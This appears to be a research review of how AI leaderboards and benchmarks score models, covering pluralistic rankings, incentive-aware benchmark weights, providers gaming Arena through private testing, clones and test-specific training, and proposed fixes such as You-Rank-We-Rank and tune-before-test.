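All these scores except win rate need a number for the value of an answer. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that leaderboards use votes because people's numerical ratings are often inaccurate. They suggest that another mechanism might work better if ratings turn out to be too noisy or too expensive. Ratings would also give providers one more thing to manipulate.

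There is some evidence that people can provide useful numbers with little extra time. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people expressed their preferences as a willingness to pay, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers drawn partly from Arena. This reportedly took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. Training on their figures produced an average squared error 56% smaller than training on votes alone, so the amounts contained information about how strongly people felt. If raters price the difference between two answers, a leaderboard can also show how much the better one adds, which the harder example requires. But consistent figures are easier to get from five people than from millions of anonymous visitors, who may use the same scale in very different ways.

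Even accurate ratings wouldn't make specialists useful to everyone. Someone with time to try only one or two models may be better served by a good all-rounder, and Donahue and Raghavan note that specialisation may no longer be desirable for such users.

### Rankings that represent groups of users

A single ranking can also serve users badly when the set of models is fixed, because it hides disagreement between users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In a second population, tastes vary much more, but for any two models, 60% of users also prefer the one that comes first in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard uses only these pairwise shares, so it ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

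Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the first population, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, while in the second, everyone finds their favourite. No number of separate comparisons can distinguish the two populations, so the leaderboard would need to record which votes come from the same person.

To rule out such results, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, borrows a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model a outside it,

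share of users who prefer a to all k models ≤ 1/k

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for its top model, its top two, its top three and so on. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than the one third allowed. Moving f into the top three solves the problem.

Haghtalab and colleagues construct stable sets in rounds. Each round selects a few models that suit many of the users whom earlier rounds left unsatisfied, then sets aside the users who are now satisfied. To identify them, each user compares several pairs, and the choice of the next pair can depend on earlier answers. To produce a ranking, the method selects sets of one, two, four, eight and so on, then lists their models in that order, leaving out repeats.

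The method guarantees only a loose upper limit on the dissatisfied share. The limit is slightly more than 16/k for a single set of k models, and about 64/k for a full ranking built by doubling the size of the sets. For a top ten, both limits exceed 100%, so they guarantee nothing. The case for using the method on a normal leaderboard therefore rests on simulations, in which it did far better than the guarantee requires.

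The main simulation used Arena data on 20 leading models from 2025. Haghtalab and colleagues created an artificial population with one cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Users in a cluster roughly followed the Bradley-Terry ranking for that category, with low, moderate or high individual variation. The ordinary overall ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five models when variation was low, and for the top five when it was moderate. It had no violations when variation was high, because no large group agreed on an excluded model. The new method's rankings were stable at every length and level of variation, and so were the rankings from a simpler version that adds one model at a time. The simpler version has no strong guarantee but did slightly better in practice.

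In practice, both methods need many comparisons. In one run, the main method sampled 39,080 users, half of whom made 24 or more comparisons. The simpler version needed 74,150 users, but typically only about five comparisons from each. Both methods also have to choose which models a person sees next, so a leaderboard can't simply apply them to votes it has already collected. They also assume that each person ranks the models in a fixed order, but someone may prefer one model for code and another for letters.

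The details of the simulation suggest that the violations mattered less to users than they might seem to. The two largest clusters, which together held 30% of users, ranked a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but it came sixth in the ordinary ranking. That share is above the limits for the top four (25%) and top five (20%) but below the limit for the top three, which fits the pattern of violations. However, the model in first place overall was a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger of the two clusters ranked it second, so those users had something close to their favourite at the top of the list.

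Local stability can't take this into account because it depends only on which model people prefer, while the weighted win rate depends on how good the answers are. Haghtalab and colleagues take the models as given and ask whether the ranking represents everyone who uses it, while Donahue and Raghavan want to change which models providers build. A stable ranking might still encourage some specialisation, since a model that is the favourite of a third of users is guaranteed a place in the top four. But it would get that place whether its answers were much better or only slightly better than the next model's. In one run with low variation, the simpler version of the method put the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in first and second place.

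## How much should a benchmark reward each capability?

A benchmark's designer can influence what providers build by choosing how much each question counts. Most benchmarks weight all questions equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, instead treat the weights as a contract in which the designer offers a reward for each improvement and a provider decides what to improve. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the choice as an election in which each performance measure ranks the models, and look for a sound way to combine the rankings. The contract view has the advantage of accounting for how the provider responds to the weights.

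### Teachers, tests and unmeasured work

The contract model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Both effects are possible, because a bonus for one task can increase total effort while drawing effort away from other tasks.

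Suppose a teacher works on basic skills (task 1) and creative thinking (task 2), would do some of both without a bonus, and takes a test that measures only the first. The best bonus per point of test score is

bonus = (B_1 − B_2 × C_12/C_22) / (1 + rσ² × (C_11 − C_12²/C_22))

Here B_1 and B_2 are the benefits of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C_11 and C_22 measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C_12 measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the test.

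If the test is perfectly accurate and B_1, B_2, C_11 and C_22 are all 1, the best bonus is 1 − C_12. This equals the full value of basic skills if the tasks don't interfere with each other (C_12 = 0), half of that value if C_12 is 0.5, and zero if every hour spent on one task comes at the expense of the other (C_12 = 1). In the last case, the school should pay a fixed salary.

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that measures coding but not tact. If the two compete for a provider's staff and computing power, the designer should give coding less weight than its value alone would justify. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This remedy is harder to apply when a provider wants a single model to do both.

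### The best weight for one question

In the simplest version of the model that Haupt and colleagues use, a benchmark has one question, or item. A provider puts in effort a and gets a score of a plus random noise with variance s. The effort costs a²/(2x), where x is the item's improvability, so a high x means that improvement is cheap. Each point of score earns the provider a reward v, which is the item's weight. The provider dislikes risk, and under the model's assumptions (normally distributed noise and a constant degree of risk aversion, r) this costs it r/2 times the variance of its reward. Its payoff is therefore

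payoff = va − a²/(2x) − rsv²/2

One more unit of effort earns v and costs a/x, so the provider's best response is a = xv. The designer values each unit of capability at w and also counts the provider's costs:

social welfare = wxv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2

This is highest when the gain from a slightly larger weight, wx, equals the added cost, (x + rs)v, so the best weight is

v* = xw/(x + rs)

The table uses w = 1, x = 2 and r = 1.

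| Noise (s) | Best weight | Gain in capability | Social welfare at the best weight | Social welfare at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.00 |

The skill is equally valuable in every row. But doubling its weight doubles the provider's effort and quadruples the cost of risk. With a noise variance of 4, rewarding the skill at its full value would be worse than having no benchmark.

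Noise doesn't reduce this provider's effort at a given weight, because its best response, xv, doesn't depend on s. Noise lowers the weight because the designer counts the provider's risk as a loss to society. A designer who cared only about users would ignore that loss and raise the weight without limit, so the formula maximises social welfare rather than user welfare.

Without noise or risk aversion, the best weight is w, however hard the item is to improve. The reward then equals the value the provider adds, as in marginal-contribution pay.

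### Weights for many questions

With several items, each number in the model becomes a list or a table:

- a lists the provider's efforts, such as pretraining (the first and most general stage of training), fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers.
- A shows how much each effort raises the score on each item, so the scores are y = Aa + ε, where ε is noise.
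- C describes the cost of effort, which totals ½aᵀCa.
- Σ (here a table, not a sum) gives the variance of the noise on each item and how far the noise on different items moves together.
- v and w list the items' weights and their values to society.

The provider maximises vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv, and its best response is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. M describes improvability, and its entry for a pair of items is large when the same training improves both. The designer maximises

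wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

which leads to the condition (M + rΣ)v = Mw. The optimal weights are therefore

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

If training for one item has no effect on the others and the items' noise is unrelated, each item gets the weight from the one-item formula. In the example above, two equally valuable items with noise variances of 1 and 4 would get weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

Spillovers between items can greatly change the optimal weights. Suppose a valuable item (w = 1) has a noise variance of 4, and a worthless one (w = 0) has a noise variance of 1. If r = 1, each item has an improvability of 2, and the pair's entry in M is 1, then the optimal weights are 0.29 and 0.24. The worthless item gets almost as much weight as the valuable one because weighting it is a less risky way to reward training that improves both.

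A capability that nobody can measure is like one measured with infinite noise, so its weight is zero. If it competes with a measured capability for effort, the weight on the measured one falls too, and the formula becomes the one for the teacher's bonus.

Haupt and colleagues show that the same condition holds for other cost curves, but M then depends on the weights, and some solutions may not be optimal. In the model, higher scores reflect real gains in capability, so it doesn't cover training aimed at the test.

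### What workers want from AI

Haupt and colleagues then audited OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. It includes MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. They estimated rough measures of welfare, improvability and noise for individual items. They left calculating optimal weights for future work, because it requires a value for r and a decision about whose welfare counts.

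For welfare, Haupt and colleagues used a survey from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers rated 844 tasks from their own occupations on two five-point scales. The first measured how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task for them, and the second measured how much collaboration between worker and AI the task would need. Haupt and colleagues treat the first rating as the desire for automation and the second as the desire for augmentation, meaning AI that works alongside people.

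They grouped the tasks into broad activities, such as scheduling work, and dropped three activities that had fewer than five rated tasks, which left 24. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then chose the five activities most relevant to each benchmark item, and the item's welfare score came from workers' ratings of those activities. The most relevant activity counted five times as much as the fifth.

Few items matched what workers wanted. When Claude judged the items in terms of automation, 6% of the total weight fell on activities with high ratings for both automation and augmentation. Between 27% and 29% fell on activities with low ratings for both, depending on whether Claude judged the items in terms of automation or augmentation.

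The second finding is that for each of the 52 maths items among the 317 compared, some general-knowledge item had a better combination of the two welfare scores. This is weaker evidence against maths than it sounds, because only eight items in the whole comparison had no superior, and about 97% of the general-knowledge items were also inferior to something. If those eight had been chosen at random, there would still have been a 23% chance that none were maths items. The better evidence is that maths items scored lower across almost the whole range on both measures, although the difference in automation scores was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

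Two people who labelled 28 of the items also ranked maths low. The detailed rankings are less reliable. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replaced Claude, the new rankings correlated with the originals at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for augmentation. Weighting the five activities equally reduced the automation correlation to 0.33.

The augmentation score has a more basic problem, because workers rated how much collaboration a task would need, not how much they wanted. A high rating might only mean that the worker expected AI to fail at the task without human help. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that workers may not know what AI can do, and that some may hide their views for fear of losing their jobs.

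Haupt and colleagues note that workers' wishes are an incomplete measure of social welfare because they leave out consumers, firms, students, scientists and risks to safety. They say they aim to show how an audit works under one explicit standard. Maths items could also deserve weight because of spillovers. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *EvoLM* that once a model had been trained on enough mathematical text, further training on maths problems also improved its reasoning on other subjects, at least up to a point.

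The survey gives some evidence that investment doesn't follow workers' wishes. Shao and colleagues matched startups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might perform. The startups were about as common for tasks workers didn't want automated as for tasks they did. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use in an earlier dataset, though some of these occupations may employ few people.

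### What it costs to improve a score

Haupt and colleagues estimated improvability using models released by Qi and colleagues, which vary in how much training they received at each stage. They used the versions with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each item, they fitted a straight line to show how the probability of a right answer changed with more pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then converted the results into dollars. They excluded 2,917 items (16.4%) because the probability was below 5% or above 95%, or because extra training seemed to lower it.

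| Cheapest way to improve the item | Share of items | Median cost of one full point |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

A full point would take an item from certainly wrong to certainly right, if the straight line held that far.

These costs don't show what a provider would pay to improve each subject directly, because all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used maths problems. For example, the audit's figure of $385 for a 10% improvement on an item about public relations theory is the cost of training the model on more maths. Qi and colleagues found that too much fine-tuning could lower scores outside maths. The audit excludes items that got worse, which makes the effect of maths training on other subjects look better than it was.

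The price of fine-tuning also seems too low. Haupt and colleagues put it at $0.0002 per example, but 250 tokens at their quoted price of $2.40 per million would cost $0.0006. At the higher price, fine-tuning would be the cheapest method for fewer items.

They argue that equal weights steer providers towards items that fine-tuning can improve easily, and that a benchmark designed with incentives in mind would reduce this distortion. Their formula implies that such a benchmark would increase it, unless the harder items are worth more or have less noise. Suppose two items have w = 1, s = 1 and r = 1, but improvabilities of 2 and 0.5. With equal weights, the provider improves the easier item four times as much as the harder one. With the optimal weights, 0.67 and 0.33, it improves the easier item eight times as much. Effort spent on the easier item also produces more value for society if improvements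 to both items are worth the same.

### Which questions give noisy results

The audit estimated noise using repeated training runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models ten times each, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training data. Haupt and colleagues compared eight runs of the largest model, with 410 million parameters, at ten points during training. They excluded 11,568 of 31,774 items (36.4%) because the model got them right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, or because the results hardly varied.

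HellaSwag was among the noisiest benchmarks, along with PIQA (physical common sense) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Adjusted for difficulty, its items still varied about three times as much between runs as those in MMLU. Haupt and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong answers in HellaSwag and PIQA were designed to fool weak models. If a model assigns two answers almost equal probability, a tiny change in training can reverse its choice.

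However, low noise doesn't always mean a question is good. The model got the median MMLU item right only 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The runs may have agreed mainly because they made the same mistakes. Van der Wal and colleagues also identified two unstable runs among the ten at this size. If the audit excluded those two, it missed the kind of training failure that a provider has most reason to fear.

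Noise on single items can also cancel out over a whole benchmark. If 1,000 items have equal and unrelated noise, their average varies about one thirty-second as much as a single item. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that HellaSwag's overall score was steady from one point in training to the next but barely separated better models from worse ones. ARC-Challenge was noisier but separated them more clearly. To know how much risk a provider faces, a designer would therefore need to know how correlated the noise is across items, which the audit doesn't estimate.

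Heineman and colleagues do support judging noise relative to something else. They tested how well benchmark results for small models predicted which training data would work best for larger ones. The ratio of the spread of scores between models to the noise was a good guide to a benchmark's reliability (a correlation of 0.79), but neither spread nor noise was a good guide alone. The optimal weight likewise depends on the ratio of improvability to noise.

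Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than the leading ones and say they can't tell which way this biases the results. The kind of question also matters. The OLMES items they tested require only a single-token answer, while the Allen Institute for AI's newer *olmo-eval* toolkit, which builds on OLMES, also supports tests of longer conversations and of models that act as agents.

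### When providers compete for first place

The main model has one provider, which earns a fixed reward per point, but a leaderboard usually rewards providers for beating one another. Haupt and colleagues therefore also model two identical providers competing for a prize. The provider with the higher score wins, and only its model goes into use. The formula for the weights has the same form as before, but r is replaced by a number that depends on the size of the prize and can be negative.

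A negative value reverses the advice about noise. Suppose two items are equally valuable (w = 1) and equally improvable (x = 2), with noise variances of 1 and 4. If winning is worth 1.7 more than losing, the less noisy item should get twice the weight of the other. If winning is worth 7.4 more, the noisier item should get 1.75 times the weight of the other. With such a large prize, providers put too much effort into overtaking each other. Noise discourages some of this effort by making the result depend less on it. A designer needs to know how much a high rank is worth before deciding whether to give noisy items less weight.

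In this version both providers also build the same model, and society gains nothing from the second one. Neither version rewards a provider more for supplying what other models lack. A designer could do this by lowering w for capabilities that existing models already provide well. But a public benchmark applies the same weights to every provider, so providers with similar technology might all switch to the same neglected capability at once.

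## How do providers game rankings, and which rules resist it?

A scoring rule can steer what providers build only if building a better model is the easiest way to get a better score. Often a provider can raise its score more easily by testing many versions of a model and publishing the luckiest, entering several copies of the same model, or training specifically for the test. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three, but even a ranking that nobody can game may reward models that add little to what users already have.

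### Private testing on Arena

Arena estimates each model's score from a limited number of votes, so the score partly reflects luck. A provider that tests several versions in private and publishes only the best one selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose all the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points (a margin of error of about ±20 points). The table shows how much the best score would then exceed the true score on average.

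| Identical versions tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only about 53% of their comparisons. But in March 2026 the first-ranked model was about 56 points ahead of the 20th, so a 20-point gain could move a model up several places.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some providers did test on this scale. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified the makers of unreleased models by asking the models who had built them, so their counts are approximate. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in March 2025 alone, just before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google between January and March. They found none from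 academic laboratories. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Testing on Arena also gives a provider the prompts that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure how such data affects performance, they trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The comparisons used ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with a language model as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of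 comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly.

Part of the advantage may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025. Training on Arena data can still make a model more useful to people who ask questions similar to those of Arena's visitors. The MMLU scores suggest that other users may gain nothing.

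### Llama 4 and Arena's new rules

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement quoted an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. In a statement Willison quoted, Arena said the experimental version was customised to suit human preferences and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

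Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. But anyone who chose it for its Arena rank got a different model from the one that had earned that rank.

Arena disputed much of what Singh and colleagues had written about private testing. It replied that any provider could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, under a policy public since March 2024. It also noted, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. But a provider that publishes only its best score is exploiting random differences of this kind.

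The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulations, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. That estimate is plausible, because 50 identical versions would produce the same gain if each score had a standard error of about 5 points. A gain of 11 points is still about a fifth of the gap between first and 20th place.

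The two sides' figures on data were closer than they seemed. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and including open-weight models brings the estimates by Singh and colleagues to 38.6%. Arena has a stronger objection to the training experiment, which used ArenaHard. That benchmark uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's Arena score would rise.

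Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough people vote on it after release. A provider that offers a model early through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena listed only 47 as retired.

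New votes correct for luck, because a version that was lucky in private testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But if the earlier votes still count, an equal number of new ones only halves the overstatement. The new rules also let providers test many versions, withdraw them and receive the conversations, so a provider can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps providers find their best models, which is a fair argument to the extent that Arena's voters want what other users want.

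Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every version tested and limiting how many a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Publication would show how many attempts a high score had taken, but the provider would still benefit from having the best of several random draws on the leaderboard.

### Extra copies as lottery tickets

Hays and colleagues study the case where every entry is public and a provider may enter the same model more than once. They assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that each provider wants to come first on one or more leaderboards.

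An extra copy of a model, or clone, gives the provider another random chance at a high rank, which can only help. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which may raise or lower those models' estimated scores, but this effect is small when there are many votes. Hays and colleagues prove that on a large leaderboard with enough votes, a provider gains by cloning any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first.

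If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

Real leaderboards are vulnerable because they collect few votes and many models have close scores. Arena typically has only tens to hundreds of votes for each pair of models. Hays and colleagues estimated the effect of cloning by treating Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as each model's true quality and simulating new votes. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, adding a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained most, while those at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing.

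Collecting more votes reduces the effect of luck on rankings only slowly. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of benchmark leaderboards, calculates that halving the expected overstatement of the winner's score takes about four times as many test tasks. It proposes adjusting scores for this bias and grouping models into tiers when the data can't show which is better. Tiers should also make clones less attractive, because a slightly luckier score would often leave a model in the same tier.

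### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes each provider commit in advance to an order for its own models:

1. Each provider submits its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. The leaderboard collects votes and estimates a Bradley-Terry score for every model, as it does now.
3. It lowers a model's score if necessary, so that no model scores higher than any model its own provider ranked above it.
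4. It ranks all the models by their corrected scores.

In step 3, each model gets the minimum of its own estimated score and the scores of all the models above it on the provider's list. Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,400, and by chance one copy's estimated score is 1,390 and the other's is 1,410. An ordinary leaderboard would give the provider a top score of 1,410. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the provider gets 1,410 only if it happened to rank the luckier copy first. Otherwise, both copies get 1,390.

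The provider can't predict which copy will be luckier, so each outcome is equally likely and its average top score is 1,400. Its top score is always that of the copy it ranked first, which is a single random draw, so a second copy doesn't raise its chance of a higher score. This works even if the leaderboard can't detect clones.

A small incentive to submit clones can remain because a clone still changes the competition that other models face. Hays and colleagues describe the limit on a provider's gain as of order 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models, so four times as many votes would halve it. Their detailed proof adds a term that shrinks as the number of models grows, and leaves the constants unspecified. The guarantee therefore applies to large leaderboards with many votes, and it can't be used to calculate how much a clone could gain on a particular one.

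In simulations of You-Rank-We-Rank, adding up to five clones brought almost no gain on average, although a few models still rose by about two places. Its rankings were also closer to the true order than ordinary rankings on all six leaderboards tested, because providers' knowledge of their own models corrected some of the noise. This advantage disappeared only when providers ranked their own models very inaccurately.

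Providers may have a reason to misreport how their own models rank. Suppose a provider has a closed model and a slightly worse open-weight model, and cares only about winning the open-weight leaderboard. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model could pull down the open-weight one, so the provider would do better to rank the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models might then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version of the method ignores the provider's ranking where the votes clearly separate two models, so that honest mistakes don't persist.

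The main unsolved problem is timing. The method assumes that providers enter all their models at once, but new models join Arena every week. A provider could enter a copy, wait for its score, and if the score was disappointing, enter another copy and rank it above the first. It could repeat this until a copy scored well by chance. Requiring new models to join the bottom of the provider's list would prevent this, but would also stop a real improvement from scoring higher than the model it replaced.

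A provider might also enter models that other companies made. The effect of such entries would fade as votes accumulated if voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but they don't. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used public Arena votes to show that extra copies of unrelated models can raise a model by up to 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest gain to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

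### Training for the test

When a benchmark's question types are known, a provider can raise its score by training on similar questions. This is hard to detect or forbid because the provider doesn't have to copy the test questions. The weights from the previous section would then reward practice at the test instead of wider improvements in capability.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game. The benchmark's designer first announces how it will test the models. Each developer i has a model of fixed underlying quality, which the designer can't observe, and chooses how much effort e_i to spend on training for the test. Its payoff is

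payoff of i = reward for its rank − cost of e_i

Chen and colleagues assume that a better model scores higher after the same amount of training and that further training brings diminishing returns. They also assume that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a better one does not shrink as the score to be matched rises.

Under these assumptions, developers in equilibrium don't train for the test, and the ranking matches the models' quality. A worse model can't stay ahead of a better one in equilibrium, because the better one's developer could catch up by spending no more than its rival spends to stay ahead. The developer in last place therefore gains nothing by training for the test, so it doesn't. The developer above it can then keep its place without training, so it doesn't train either, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the ranking.

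This equilibrium exists only if, for every model below first place,

cost of overtaking the model one place above ≥ extra reward for doing so

If the condition fails anywhere in the ranking, there is no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 6, and the weaker of two developers can take the lead by spending 3 on training. It would gain 4 in reward, which is more than it spends, so it trains. The stronger developer can then retake the lead for less than 3, which wastes the weaker one's spending. If the weaker developer gives up, the stronger one can stop too, and the cycle can start again. If taking the lead cost 5, the weaker developer wouldn't try, because it would still gain only 4.

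According to the paper's abstract, current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem shows this only where overtaking a competitor takes little effort compared with the reward. This condition is most likely to hold when scores are close together and first place is worth much more than second. It is less likely to hold when rewards decline gradually with rank.

A benchmark designer usually can't control how much a high rank is worth, but can make it harder to overtake other models. Chen and colleagues analyse a protocol called tune-before-test, in which the designer gives every model the same amount of training for the benchmark before scoring it. Every model then gets the easy gains, and a developer that trains further for the test can add only much smaller ones. With enough of this training by the designer, there is an equilibrium in which developers don't train for the test themselves,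 and the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality.

They tested the idea on Winogrande, a benchmark about which noun a pronoun refers to, with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using size as a stand-in for quality. Without tune-before-test, 18 extra training steps would have changed the ranking. After every model was tuned for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change it. Much less tuning might be enough in practice. If moving up a place were worth 1,000 extra steps to a developer, their formula implies that tuning each model for about four steps would remove the incentive.

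The figure of 384,668 is extrapolated from curves fitted to at most 3,000 training steps. Each model was also at least twice the size of the next smallest, while leading models from different companies may be much closer in quality, which would make overtaking easier.

Tune-before-test also has practical limits. The designer must be able to train every model, which is simple when the weights are public but requires the provider's cooperation when they aren't. The designer also needs suitable training questions, which an arena with open-ended prompts doesn't have. Finally, the protocol tests a tuned model rather than the one customers use. It measures how good a model can become at a task with some training, which is more useful to a company that plans to train the model further than to someone who wants a chatbot that works today.

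### How many tasks must a provider rig?

The way a benchmark combines its results also affects how easily a provider can game it. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. Training on a task's test data is like bribing that voter to move one candidate up. They ask how many tasks a developer would have to rig to put a given model in first place.

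They compared four rules on two collections of tasks: MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models. One rule ranks models by mean score and another by median score. Under pairwise majority, the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. The table shows how many tasks a developer would need to rig for the median model.

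| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because a perfect score on a task earns no more than a narrow first place. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every benchmark. That offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem for both of these collections.

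Strong models are more likely than the median model to cheat their way to first place because they need to rig fewer tasks. On MMLU, rigging five subjects or fewer would be enough for 14% of models to reach first place under mean score and 5% under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were about 1% and 0.5%, and pairwise majority was slightly more resistant than mean win rate, at 0.3%. These calculations favour the cheat by assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks.

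Under mean win rate, a model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison, and small differences in task scores can change the ranking. For these reasons, the developers of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, chose mean score instead for a new leaderboard in 2025.

Mean win rate also penalizes specialists, which is the more serious drawback for users. In the first section's example, the specialist has a higher mean score than the incumbent (0.37 against 0.20) but wins only one of the three tasks, while the near-copy wins two.

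Suppose the specialist got its high score on law by training on the benchmark's legal questions and is no better at law than the incumbent. Mean win rate limits the reward for this trick because it gives little credit for a large lead on one task, but it undervalues a real specialist for the same reason. Mean score rewards both the real specialist and the one that trained on the benchmark. A designer who wants providers to build specialists therefore has to give credit for large leads and find another way to check that they are real, such as testing on questions that no provider has seen.

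## Can a platform that assigns queries to models pay for quality?

A router can influence providers more directly than a leaderboard, because it decides which provider gets each query and the user's payment for it. Most routers pay a posted price per token, regardless of how good the answer is. Under such prices, providers may put too much computation into an answer, or too little if users can't tell which model produced it. Auctions and performance contracts can correct both errors in theory, but only if someone can measure what an answer is worth.

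### Too much computation per answer

A language model can spend more computation on an answer, for example by reasoning at greater length or by producing several answers and keeping the best. More of this test-time compute usually makes answers more accurate, but it also uses more tokens, and the user pays for all of them, including hidden reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies how much computation providers choose when they compete for users.

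In the paper's opening example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and two providers each charge 25% more than their costs. The table shows the results in dollars.

| Provider and compute | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's value after paying | Provider's profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
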